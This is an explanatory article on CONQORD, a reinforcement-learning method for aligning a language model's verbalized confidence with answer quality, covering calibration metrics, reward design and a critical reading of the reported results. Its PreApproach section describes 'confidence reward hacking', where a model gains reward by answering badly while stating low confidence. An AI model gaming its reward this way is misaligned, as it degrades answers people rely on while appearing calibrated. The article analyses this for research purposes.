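# CONQORD: reinforcement learning to match a language model's stated confidence to the quality of its answers

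## What problem was CONQORD meant to solve?

CONQORD uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to state higher confidence in its better answers than in its worse ones. It has two rewards, one for the quality of the answers and one for ordering them correctly by confidence. Tao, Yao and seven colleagues at Alibaba Group and the Chinese Academy of Sciences introduced it in *When to Trust LLMs*, published in August 2024 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The name is short for "confidence-quality-order-preserving alignment approach" and sounds like "concord".

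A chatbot's stated confidence can help a user decide whether to accept an answer or look it up, but it can be high even when the answer is wrong. Tao and colleagues asked which US state produces the most peaches, using three existing ways of prompting for confidence. Each time, the answer was Georgia with a confidence of 0.9, though the correct answer is California. When they asked how long to wait before filing a missing person report, the answers were 24 or 48 hours, all wrong and all with a confidence of 0.9.

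In an experiment with 5,151 participants, confidence indicators changed first impressions of a chatbot's answer, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct (Augenstein, 2026, *When Should I Trust This?*). The same project found that people interpret an AI system's confidence in diverse and ambiguous ways. Calibration researchers, however, have settled on one interpretation.

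### Calibration

Verbalized confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that a language model writes beside its answer to say how likely the answer is to be right. It differs from the probabilities the model computes for each next token (a word or piece of a word), which concern wording. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* that when a true claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing can have a low probability. Companies that sell access to their models also often withhold the token probabilities, but anyone can ask for a written number.

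A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of all the answers that carry 0.9, nine in ten are correct, and the same holds at every other value:

P(answer is right | stated confidence = p) = p

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so one wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated. A calibrated model gets about one in ten answers wrong at that confidence level.

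The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and take the gap between average confidence and share of right answers in each. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size, and lower is better:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Here is an invented example with 100 answers in three groups.

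| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.20. Most of that comes from the answers at 0.9 confidence, where the model is overconfident. At 0.2 confidence it is underconfident, and that gap also adds to the ECE because the formula uses absolute values.

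Tao and colleagues describe ECE as an "average (squared) error". By that definition, the 0.20 above would be 0.05. Their figures fit an average of absolute gaps better. They report an ECE of 0.63 for a model that is right on 24% of questions. If the gaps were squared, that model's ECE would be only 0.58 even if it always stated a confidence of 1.0.

### Calibration without discrimination

Suppose a model is right on 33 of 100 questions and states a confidence of 0.33 for every answer. Its ECE is zero because all the answers fall into one group, where confidence equals accuracy. But the user can't tell from these scores which 33 answers to trust. The model's confidence lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level.

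A model with the same 33 right answers might state a confidence of 0.9 for each of them and 0.8 for each of the 67 wrong ones. Its ECE would be about 0.57, which is terrible, but anyone who noticed the pattern could use a threshold of 0.85 to separate all the right answers from the wrong ones.

Models do sometimes state the same confidence for every answer. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and asked it to reason step by step before answering. It got 93.6% right and gave a confidence of 100% every time. Its ECE was 0.064, which is close to ideal, even though its stated confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

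So a fair test needs a second kind of measure. Tao and colleagues used two correlation coefficients, each running from −1 to 1. With right answers coded as 1 and wrong ones as 0, Pearson correlation measures how closely confidence and correctness rise together along a straight line. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. A positive value means right answers carry higher confidence on average, and a value near zero means confidence does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it depends on the order of the confidences but not their spacing. For the table above, Pearson is 0.23 and Spearman is 0.22. The two coefficients are identical if a model uses only two confidence values. If confidence is constant, both are undefined because its standard deviation is zero.

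Other researchers prefer the AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Confidence assigned at random gives an AUROC of about 0.5.

### Earlier attempts

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, to state its confidence in its answers to about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions. The training targeted only the confidence and left the answers unchanged. They labeled each answer with GPT-3's accuracy on questions of that type. If GPT-3 solved a fifth of the problems in a category, every answer in that category got the label 20%, including the correct ones. They admitted that this could produce poor labels. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low confidence because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplication.

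Supervised training worked fairly well on unfamiliar questions. On problems with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208, the trained model's mean squared error between confidence and correctness was 0.220, compared with 0.374 for GPT-3's token probabilities and 0.341 for a constant confidence carried over from the training questions. On multiplication and division, the trained model scored 0.155 and the constant 0.153, so training brought no improvement by this measure. Lin and colleagues considered supervised training less principled than reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right. They chose supervised training partly because OpenAI's interface made it easier.

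Work in 2023 instead left the models unchanged, and *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) changed only the prompt. Its top-k method asks the model for several guesses, each with a probability, and keeps the one with the highest probability. The idea comes from psychology research showing that people are less overconfident when they consider alternatives before answering. With GPT-3.5 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, expected calibration error fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.065 with four. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it fell from 0.389 to 0.203, which is still large.

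Xiong and colleagues compared a wider range of prompts, including chain-of-thought, which asks for reasoning before the answer. Across their models, the stated confidences were mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and they suspected the models were imitating how people talk. Better prompts lowered ECE but left discrimination close to chance. Sampling, which has the model answer the same question five times and uses the share of samples that agree with an answer as its confidence, helped more. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, this raised AUROC from 0.548 to 0.927, but the average over five datasets rose only from 0.564 to 0.730, and every question required five runs.

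A variant weights the samples by their stated confidence. If three samples give answer A with confidence 0.9, A with 0.8 and B with 0.7, the combined confidence in A is (0.9 + 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7), or about 0.71.

Tao and colleagues objected that these methods rest on heuristics, such as agreement among samples or the listing of alternatives, that may have little to do with whether an answer is good. They argued that the field lacked "a gold standard for confidence that directly reflects response quality". On the peach question, for example, a model that has absorbed a popular misconception may well answer "Georgia" five times out of five, and the agreement will look like certainty.

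The complaint is fair for the prompting methods, which never adjust the model. It applies less well to Lin and colleagues, who trained their model with a signal tied to correctness. The main weakness of their method was that it required sorting questions into types of known difficulty, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for the questions people ask a chatbot.

Models newer than those of 2023 are still overconfident, but the problem now varies a great deal from one model to another. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models had to name the author of a text. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated a mean confidence of 43% and was right 5% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2 was underconfident, with 17.5% confidence and 27% accuracy. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open conjectures in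 geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its probabilities were poorly calibrated (far too high) but showed some discrimination, since more often than not they were higher for the problems it went on to solve.

### Training from a score

Tao and colleagues used reinforcement learning because it requires only a score for whatever the model writes, not examples of correct confidence to copy.

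For open-ended answers the score usually comes from a reward model, a second language model that reads a question and an answer and outputs one number. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same question, where people have marked one as better. Training minimizes

loss = −log σ(R(x, better answer) − R(x, worse answer))

where x is the question, R is the reward model's score and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the better answer scores 2 and the worse one 1, the loss is 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round it is 1.31. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding 5 to both scores changes nothing. A score of 2 is therefore not a probability of being right, and the loss never compares answers to different questions.

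Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the algorithm that uses scores to update the language model. The language model writes answers to a batch of questions, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected reward. PPO then raises the probability of tokens in answers that score above the estimate and lowers it for tokens in answers that score below. It limits the size of each update, which is why it is called "proximal", and repeats the cycle with new answers.

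A reward model is only an approximation of human judgement, and a language model under enough training pressure can drift towards odd text that happens to score well. The standard safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the original model:

final reward = reward − β × KL(current model ‖ original model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. For a single answer, it is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Tao and colleagues set β to 0.005, so an answer that has become a thousand times more probable than it was originally loses about 0.035 points of reward. That is a small penalty if good and bad answers differ by a whole point.

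Training on human preferences may also be a cause of the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open-weight models before and after the training that makes them chat assistants. In normal chat use, ECE computed from token probabilities was on average 0.158 higher after this training. The training combines several stages, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, though earlier work cited in the paper found that reward models favour confident wording. PPO can either increase or reduce overconfidence. The model writes its confidence as part of its output, so PPO can train it along with the answer if a term in the reward depends on that confidence.

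## How does CONQORD's reward work?

Before CONQORD, Tao and colleagues tried a simpler method called PreApproach, in which one reward model scores an answer and its confidence together. This improved calibration but made the answers slightly worse, so CONQORD splits the reward in two.

### PreApproach

PreApproach uses the same kind of preference pairs as an ordinary reward model. Tao and colleagues treated the preferred answer in each pair as good and the other as bad. They made two copies of each answer, wrote a confidence of 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other, and labeled each copy "chosen" or "rejected".

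| Answer | With confidence 0.9 | With confidence 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Good | chosen | rejected |
| Bad | rejected | chosen |

CONQORD then trained a reward model to score chosen copies above rejected ones, and used PPO to train LLaMA-2 7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, to earn high scores from it.

CONQORD tests the trained model on TruthfulQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell on both, but so did accuracy. The paper later calls the loss of accuracy "a notable performance drop", though it was small. The bar chart doesn't give exact values, but its accuracy axis covers only 0.22 to 0.24 for TruthfulQA and 0.43 to 0.445 for Natural Questions, so neither drop can be much more than two percentage points. With 817 questions in one test and 500 in the other, differences of that size could be due to chance.

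Tao and colleagues suspect that a language model can earn reward by answering badly, as long as it states low confidence, because a bad answer with a confidence of 0.1 counts as "chosen". The table above shows why the reward model might allow this. A good answer at 0.9 and a bad answer at 0.1 are both chosen, and training only compares chosen copies with rejected ones, so nothing in the data requires the good answer to score higher.

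The shortcut can even lead to a higher reward than trying to answer correctly. Suppose the reward is 1 when the confidence suits the answer and −1 when it doesn't, and the model gets a certain kind of question right half the time but can't tell when. Its average reward is 0 if it tries its best, whether it states a confidence of 0.9 or 0.1, but 1 if it writes nonsense and states 0.1. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) named this behavior "confidence reward hacking" in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. It remains a guess that PreApproach led to this behavior, since Tao and colleagues don't show that the additional wrong answers had low confidence.

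A single reward model might avoid the problem if it were first trained to judge quality. PPO-M, a similar method from *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), starts with reward models that already score answers by quality and trains them further on answers with stated confidences. CONQORD instead handles quality and confidence separately.

### The quality reward

Tao and colleagues reasoned that matching confidence to the quality of an answer requires a good measure of quality, so they trained a reward model on answers alone, using the ranking loss from the previous section. R_Q(x, y) is its score for answer y to question x. The sigmoid of the gap between two scores is the model's estimate of how likely people are to prefer the higher-scored answer. It is 88% for a gap of 2 and 98% for a gap of 4.

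The loss comes from Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023), which also tested a version that pushes the scores further apart when people strongly prefer one answer. Meta found that this made its helpfulness reward model more accurate. CONQORD uses the version without this change, although the size of the gaps between scores matters more in CONQORD than in ordinary training, because the second reward is multiplied by those gaps.

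R_Q depends on the question and the answer but not on the stated confidence. This is sensible, because *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* reports that the reward models developers use for PPO are biased towards high stated confidence, whatever the quality of the answer. If R_Q had the same bias and took the confidence as input, stating a higher confidence could raise R_Q without any improvement in the answer.

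### The order-preserving alignment reward

For the confidence, Tao and colleagues began with a rule about any two answers i and j:

c_i ≤ c_j ⟺ R_Q(x_i, y_i) ≤ R_Q(x_j, y_j)

The letter c stands for confidence, and the double arrow means that each side is true exactly when the other is. Sorting the answers by confidence should therefore give the same order as sorting them by quality score.

A rule like this is either true or false, but reinforcement learning works better with a score that has degrees. The order-preserving alignment reward supplies one for each answer i:

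R_A(x_i, y_i, c_i) = Σ (c_i − c_j) × (R_Q(x_i, y_i) − R_Q(x_j, y_j)), summed over all j ≠ i

The alignment reward for answer i is a sum of products, one for each other answer j. Each product is the difference in confidence between i and j multiplied by the difference in their quality scores. It is positive if i is higher than j in both confidence and quality or lower in both, and negative if one answer has the higher confidence and the other has the higher quality score.

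Tao and colleagues sum over "all samples", which presumably means all the answers in one training batch. If so, answers i and j usually belong to different questions.

The total reward adds the two components:

R_O(x_i, y_i, c_i) = R_Q(x_i, y_i) + α × R_A(x_i, y_i, c_i)

Alpha (α) sets the weight of the alignment reward. At 0, only the quality of the answer counts.

### A worked example

An example batch has three answers, A, B and C, with quality scores of 2, 0 and −2 and confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The answers rank in the same order on quality and confidence, so for every pair, the difference in quality multiplied by the difference in confidence is positive.

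- R_A for A = (0.9 − 0.6) × (2 − 0) + (0.9 − 0.3) × (2 + 2) = 0.6 + 2.4 = 3.0
- R_A for B = (0.6 − 0.9) × (0 − 2) + (0.6 − 0.3) × (0 + 2) = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2
- R_A for C = (0.3 − 0.9) × (−2 − 2) + (0.3 − 0.6) × (−2 − 0) = 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.0

With alpha at 0.4, A's total reward is 2 + 0.4 × 3.0 = 3.2, B's is 0.48 and C's is −0.8. C earns as much alignment reward as A because its low confidence fits its bad answer as well as A's high confidence fits its good one. A still has the highest total and C the lowest, though this depends on alpha and the batch size.

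The next table keeps the three answers and changes only their confidences.

| Confidence in A, B, C | R_A for A, B, C | Total for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 (right order) | 3.0, 1.2, 3.0 | 3.2, 0.48, −0.8 |
| 0.6, 0.9, 0.3 (A and B swapped) | 0.6, 0.6, 2.4 | 2.24, 0.24, −1.04 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 (all equal) | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, −2 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 (reversed) | −3.0, −1.2, −3.0 | 0.8, −0.48, −3.2 |

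Reversing the confidences flips the sign of every R_A, and making them equal sets every R_A to zero. The reward for one answer also depends on what the model wrote for the others. When A and B swap confidences, C also loses 0.6 points of R_A, even though its own answer and confidence haven't changed.

The reward depends on the size of the differences in confidence as well as the order. Confidences of 0.61, 0.60 and 0.59 also put the answers in the right order, but the differences are a thirtieth of what they were in the earlier example. R_A therefore shrinks by the same factor, to 0.1, 0.04 and 0.1.

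A little algebra shows which way the reward pushes each confidence. For a batch of n answers, with c̄ the average confidence and q̄ the average quality score, the formula is equivalent to

R_A for answer i = n × [(c_i − c̄) × (q_i − q̄) + cov(c, q)]

where q_i is the quality score of answer i and cov(c, q) is the covariance of confidence and quality in the batch. Covariance is also the numerator of the Pearson correlation, so CONQORD trains on a close relative of one of the measures in its evaluation, with the reward model's scores in place of right and wrong.

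Raising one answer's confidence, with everything else fixed, increases its R_A if its quality score is above the batch average and decreases its R_A if the score is below. In the example, each additional 0.1 of confidence adds 0.6 to A's R_A and subtracts 0.6 from C's. PPO then makes the model more likely to state high confidence with answers like A and less likely to do so with answers like C.

### Training

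Tao and colleagues first trained the quality reward model on the Helpful and Harmless dataset from the AI company Anthropic, which they had also adapted for PreApproach. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected the data. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, saw two possible replies at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. The core of the dataset has about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm.

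Anthropic told the workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred replies with links that did not work. Its own researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. A reward model trained on such data predicts what people like, which is not always what is true. If it gives "Georgia" a high score on the peach question, the alignment reward will reinforce high confidence in that answer.

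The second step is PPO, which uses four networks: the language model in training (the actor), the reward model, the value model and an unchanged copy of the original language model (the reference model). Tao and colleagues gave all four the same architecture.

In each round, the actor generates answers and states its confidence in each. The reward model scores the answers, and the formula for R_A combines these scores with the confidences. PPO then updates the actor. Because the reward applies to the whole output, the actor can increase it by giving a better answer or by stating a confidence that better matches the answer's quality.

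Tao and colleagues used a prompt that asks the model for a number from 0.0 to 1.0 for how likely its answer is to be "truthful and informative". The prompt includes two sample questions. One has an answer with a confidence of 0.9. The other asks how many episodes there are in the second season of *Breaking Bad*, and its answer is 5 with a confidence of 0.2 (the correct number is 13). The prompt therefore already pairs a wrong answer with low confidence, but the comparison with the untrained Vanilla models is fair because they got the same prompt.

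The reference model is used to compute the drift penalty, which lowers the reward as the actor moves away from the original model. The final reward is R_O − β × KL(actor ‖ reference model). Meta's *Llama 2* paper states that the penalty also makes training more stable. Most of CONQORD's settings match those in *Llama 2*, but two differ.

| Setting | CONQORD | LLaMA-2 chat models, 7B and 13B |
|---|---|---|
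| Weight of the drift penalty (β) | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Answers per PPO batch | 32 | 512 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶, constant | 10⁻⁶, constant |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Updates per mini-batch | 1 | 1 |

Tao and colleagues cite Meta's paper as the precedent for a penalty weight of 0.005, but Meta used that value only for its models with 34 and 70 billion parameters. For models with 7 or 13 billion, the sizes CONQORD uses, Meta set the weight to 0.01. Meta also rescaled the reward model's scores to keep them in proportion to the penalty, a step that CONQORD's formula doesn't include.

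The batch size also affects the balance between the two rewards, because R_A is a sum that grows with the number of answers in the batch, while R_Q does not. Suppose the batch in the example had thirty answers, ten each like A, B and C. R_A for an answer like A would then be 30 instead of 3.0. At an alpha of 0.4, alignment would contribute 12 points to that answer's reward and quality would contribute 2. Unless the code divides by the number of answers, the alignment reward at a batch size of 32 has far more influence than one would expect from an alpha of 0.4.

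Tao and colleagues used an alpha of 0.4 in all the main experiments and also tried values from 0 to 1. The main experiments ran on eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

### No target confidence

CONQORD trains a language model without anyone specifying what confidence an answer should have. The preference data contain no confidences, and the formula for R_A only compares the confidences that the model writes.

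Tao and colleagues count this as an advantage over PreApproach, where they had to choose the numbers. A reward model trained only on confidences of 0.1 and 0.9 may treat confidence as a choice between two extremes, and it has no examples of how to score a confidence of 0.6. They argue that CONQORD avoids this bias and lets the model find its own confidence "in a more nuanced and unbiased manner". As evidence that CONQORD is more robust, they cite tests with different values of alpha, in which it did better than PreApproach.

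The criticism of PreApproach is reasonable, since two hand-picked numbers provide little information about the range between them. But although CONQORD allows intermediate confidences, R_A doesn't favor them either. In the three-answer example, B's quality score is exactly the average, and if A and C keep their confidences, R_A for B is 1.2 whether B's confidence is 0, 0.6 or 1.

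## How much did calibration improve, and compared with what?

Tao and colleagues tested CONQORD on four open-weight models and two sets of questions. In seven of the eight comparisons, CONQORD had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than any of three prompting methods. But the trained models' confidence only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones, and the models were often less accurate than the same models prompted to reason first.

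### The tests

The four models tested, all from 2023, were LLaMA-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and Zephyr 7B, a chat model that Hugging Face built from Mistral 7B. The questions were all 817 in TruthfulQA and a random 500 from Natural Questions, a sample size chosen to limit costs.

GPT-4 graded each answer 1 if it had the same meaning as a reference answer or was included in it, and 0 otherwise. The models were prompted to estimate something slightly different, how likely an answer is to be "truthful and informative". An answer can be both and still differ from the reference. Tao and colleagues don't report checking GPT-4's grades against human ones.

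The three baselines leave the models untrained:

- Vanilla uses the same prompt as CONQORD and asks directly for an answer and a confidence.
- Top-k asks for the two best answers, each with a probability.
- CoT+Agg combines chain-of-thought prompting with the aggregation of several sampled answers, but the paper doesn't give the number of samples.

The prompts include worked examples with different confidences. The prompt for Vanilla and CONQORD has one question answered with 0.9 confidence and another with 0.2. The Top-k prompt has a first answer at 0.9 and a second at 0.0, and the CoT+Agg prompt has a single answer at 0.9. Only the Vanilla and CONQORD prompt therefore includes a question whose best answer has low confidence.

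### Calibration error

For the two LLaMA-2 models, the ECE figures were as follows.

| Model and questions | Vanilla | Top-k | CoT+Agg | CONQORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.6327 | 0.5339 | 0.4086 | 0.1856 |
| 7B, Natural Questions | 0.4588 | 0.4046 | 0.3274 | 0.2270 |
| 13B, TruthfulQA | 0.5887 | 0.4950 | 0.3696 | 0.4942 |
| 13B, Natural Questions | 0.3892 | 0.3676 | 0.3110 | 0.2922 |

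CONQORD also had the lowest ECE in all four comparisons with Zephyr and Mistral. Its best result was with Mistral on TruthfulQA, where its ECE was 0.0228, compared with 0.3379 for Vanilla. That is about as low as one could expect with 817 questions. Even a perfectly calibrated model that spread its answers evenly over ten confidence groups would have an ECE of about 0.035, because the share of right answers in each group varies by chance.

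The exception is LLaMA-2 13B on TruthfulQA, where CoT+Agg did much better than CONQORD and even Top-k came within 0.001 of it. CONQORD's lead on Natural Questions with the same model is only 0.019, which could easily be chance with 500 questions. CONQORD's improvement was much larger with LLaMA-2 7B than with LLaMA-2 13B, and Tao and colleagues don't explain why.

### Lower confidence or better answers?

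ECE can fall because a model becomes less confident or because it gets more answers right. The accuracy figures help to tell these apart.

| Model and questions | Vanilla | Top-k | CoT+Agg | CONQORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.2387 | 0.3611 | 0.3488 | 0.2387 |
| 7B, Natural Questions | 0.4340 | 0.4940 | 0.4900 | 0.4400 |
| 13B, TruthfulQA | 0.3048 | 0.4002 | 0.5100 | 0.3011 |
| 13B, Natural Questions | 0.5040 | 0.5100 | 0.5820 | 0.4980 |

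A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its ECE, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident in every confidence group. For Vanilla and Top-k, the sum is between 0.87 and 0.90 in every row. This suggests that the untrained models stated a confidence of about 0.9 for nearly every answer, the same number used in the prompts' examples.

Top-k may have lowered ECE mainly by making answers more accurate, without changing average confidence. With LLaMA-2 7B on TruthfulQA, it raised accuracy by 12 percentage points and lowered ECE by 0.10. The same explanation fits the case where CONQORD did worse. In that case, CoT+Agg raised accuracy by 21 points and lowered ECE by 0.22, and its average confidence may still have been as high as 0.88.

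CONQORD's accuracy with the LLaMA-2 models was almost the same as Vanilla's, so its lower ECE must come from changes in stated confidence. With the 7B model, the average confidence was at most 0.42 on TruthfulQA and 0.67 on Natural Questions. With the 13B model, it could still have been about 0.8 on both datasets, far too high for a model that gets 30% or 50% of answers right.

Training on the quality reward doesn't seem to have made the answers more accurate. LLaMA-2 7B got 195 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions right both before and after training. Zephyr's accuracy on the same questions fell from 0.4213 to 0.3696, somewhat more than chance would usually produce, so the claim that CONQORD preserves the quality of answers has at least one exception. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that CONQORD "still has room for improvement" compared with chain-of-thought prompting. They don't report results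 for a CONQORD-trained model given the chain-of-thought prompt, though the method allows it.

On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2 13B, CoT+Agg answered 51% of the questions correctly, compared with 30% for CONQORD, and also had the lower ECE. This is a serious point against CONQORD for someone who wants correct answers. CoT+Agg takes more compute to run, since the model writes out its reasoning and answers several times, but it requires no training.

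### Correlation with right answers

The correlations between confidence and correctness matter as much as ECE, because a model can get a low ECE by always stating the same confidence, which doesn't help anyone pick out the right answers. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation first and the Spearman correlation second.

| Model and questions | Vanilla | Top-k | CoT+Agg | CONQORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
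| 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.015, 0.016 | −0.052, −0.058 | −0.028, −0.028 | 0.109, 0.110 |
| 7B, Natural Questions | 0.079, 0.079 | −0.027, −0.027 | 0.302, 0.302 | 0.182, 0.182 |
| 13B, TruthfulQA | 0.058, 0.062 | −0.030, 0.006 | 0.068, 0.068 | 0.100, 0.179 |
| 13B, Natural Questions | 0.038, 0.038 | 0.090, 0.090 | 0.078, 0.078 | 0.101, 0.116 |

CONQORD's correlations are positive in all eight comparisons, including those with Zephyr and Mistral, and range from about 0.10 to 0.41. With both LLaMA-2 models, CONQORD's correlations are statistically significant (chance alone would rarely produce them), while most of the baselines' are not. So the training did make the models' stated confidence reflect the quality of their answers to some extent.

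After CONQORD training, the models' stated confidence was still only weakly related to whether their answers were right. Suppose LLaMA-2 7B gave half of its TruthfulQA answers a higher confidence and half a lower one. A correlation of 0.109 would then mean that about 29% of the higher-confidence answers were right, compared with 19% of the others. A user who trusted the higher-confidence answers would still be wrong most of the time.

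On Natural Questions with the same model, CoT+Agg had the better correlation, 0.302 against CONQORD's 0.182. That is a clear lead, though Tao and colleagues call it marginal and say that CONQORD's superiority is evident from its ECE. If answers were split evenly between high and low confidence, CoT+Agg's figure would correspond to 64% right in the high-confidence half and 34% in the other, and CONQORD's to 53% and 35%. On this dataset CoT+Agg was better at indicating which answers to trust, although CONQORD was better at keeping overall confidence down.

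### Two oddities in the numbers

On Natural Questions, the Pearson and Spearman correlations are identical to four decimal places for every method with LLaMA-2 7B, and for every method except CONQORD with LLaMA-2 13B. The two coefficients coincide when confidence has only two values, so the models probably used just two, though the paper doesn't give the distribution of confidences. Vanilla's values could be the 0.9 and 0.2 in its prompt, while CONQORD's would fit a reward that favors extreme confidences. Such clustering is plausible because *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) later found that stated confidences concentrate on the same few values for right and wrong answers, even after training aimed at calibration.

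It is harder to explain why CoT+Agg would have only two confidence values, because combining the confidences of several samples should produce many different numbers. Perhaps Tao and colleagues aggregated only the answers, or converted the confidences to "high" and "low" before calculating the correlations. If they left out part of the aggregation, the baseline was weaker than the original method.

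The number of questions is also uncertain. For CoT+Agg with LLaMA-2 13B on TruthfulQA, the paper reports a correlation of 0.0683 and a p-value of 0.1272. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero if confidence and correctness were unrelated, and it depends on the number of questions. These figures fit about 500 questions, whereas all 817 questions in TruthfulQA would give a p-value of about 0.05. The accuracy of 0.5100 also fits 500 questions, since it is exactly 255 out of 500 but no whole number out of 817 gives it. This baseline therefore probably ran on only part of TruthfulQA, in the one comparison that CONQORD lost. That would matter little to the 21-point gap in accuracy if the 500 questions were a random sample, but it would have given CoT+Agg an unfair advantage if they were easier than the rest.

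Some other figures don't fit the stated totals either. An accuracy of 0.3495 for Mistral on Natural Questions is impossible with 500 questions, and Zephyr's 0.4213 is impossible with 817. The researchers may have dropped answers from which they couldn't extract a confidence. That would be reasonable, but if the methods lost different questions, their scores wouldn't be directly comparable.

### Changing the weight of the alignment reward

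Tao and colleagues also trained models with alpha, the weight of the order-preserving alignment reward, set to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The model with alpha at 0 trains on the quality reward alone. It is a useful control because reinforcement learning might change a model's confidence even without a reward for doing so.

ECE fell steadily as alpha rose, while accuracy hardly changed. This is the best evidence in the paper that the alignment reward itself improves calibration, because nothing else in the training changed. ECE kept falling as alpha rose above 0.4, the value used in the main experiments, so a higher alpha might have improved the main results. CONQORD also had lower ECE and higher accuracy than PreApproach, the earlier attempt with a single reward model, across a range of alphas.

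The results of this experiment include ECE and accuracy but not correlation. A higher alpha may simply have lowered the model's confidence in all its answers, which would reduce ECE in an overconfident model without making its confidence any better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Deciding when to look things up

Tao and colleagues used CONQORD's confidence to decide when to use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for relevant text and adds it to the prompt. If the confidence was below 0.8 on TruthfulQA or 0.7 on Natural Questions, the program retrieved text and the model answered again. Otherwise, they kept the first answer.

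Answers with confidence above the threshold were more accurate than those below it, and retrieval improved the low-confidence answers significantly. On TruthfulQA, retrieval made the high-confidence answers somewhat worse, which is a good reason not to retrieve for every question. The researchers attribute this decline to misleading material in the retrieved text.

The experiment shows a practical use for confidence, but it is weak evidence for CONQORD itself. It doesn't compare CONQORD's confidence with another trigger, such as the confidence of a model without CONQORD training or the agreement among several samples. The thresholds also differ between datasets, and the paper calls them "suitable" but doesn't mention using separate questions to choose them. A developer who didn't know the right threshold in advance might gain less.

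### Two examples

CONQORD improved the answer to the peach question and the confidence score on the missing-person question. It correctly named California instead of Georgia as the top peach producer, with a confidence of 0.8. It still wrongly said that one should wait 24 hours before filing a missing-person report, but gave that answer a confidence of 0.0 instead of 0.9.

The missing-person example is more typical of the results than the California answer, because CONQORD mostly changed confidence, not accuracy. With LLaMA-2 7B, at least, for every TruthfulQA answer that training corrected, it made another one wrong. It is also strange to give an answer with a confidence of 0.0, which literally means that the answer has no chance of being correct.

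### Missing baselines

All three baselines in the main comparison are prompts, so CONQORD had the advantage of training. The only other trained method in the paper is PreApproach, which Tao and colleagues invented themselves and had already found inadequate. The results therefore can't show whether CONQORD's reward is better than other ways of training.

The simplest missing comparison is recalibration after training. A developer can take a few hundred questions with known answers, check how often the model is right when it states a confidence of 0.9, and replace 0.9 with that share. LLaMA-2 7B was right on 24% of the TruthfulQA questions. If a developer replaced every confidence with 0.24, the model's ECE on similar questions would be close to zero, far below CONQORD's 0.1856. The confidence would then be useless for picking out right answers, but a separate replacement for each stated value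 would keep whatever ability the model had to tell right answers from wrong ones.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on training models to state their confidence, included a stronger kind of baseline. This was a probe, a small classifier trained to read a language model's internal activations and predict whether the model's answer is right. With Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the probe had an ECE of 0.0189, compared with 0.3459 for the untrained model's stated confidence. The probe also separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.8173.

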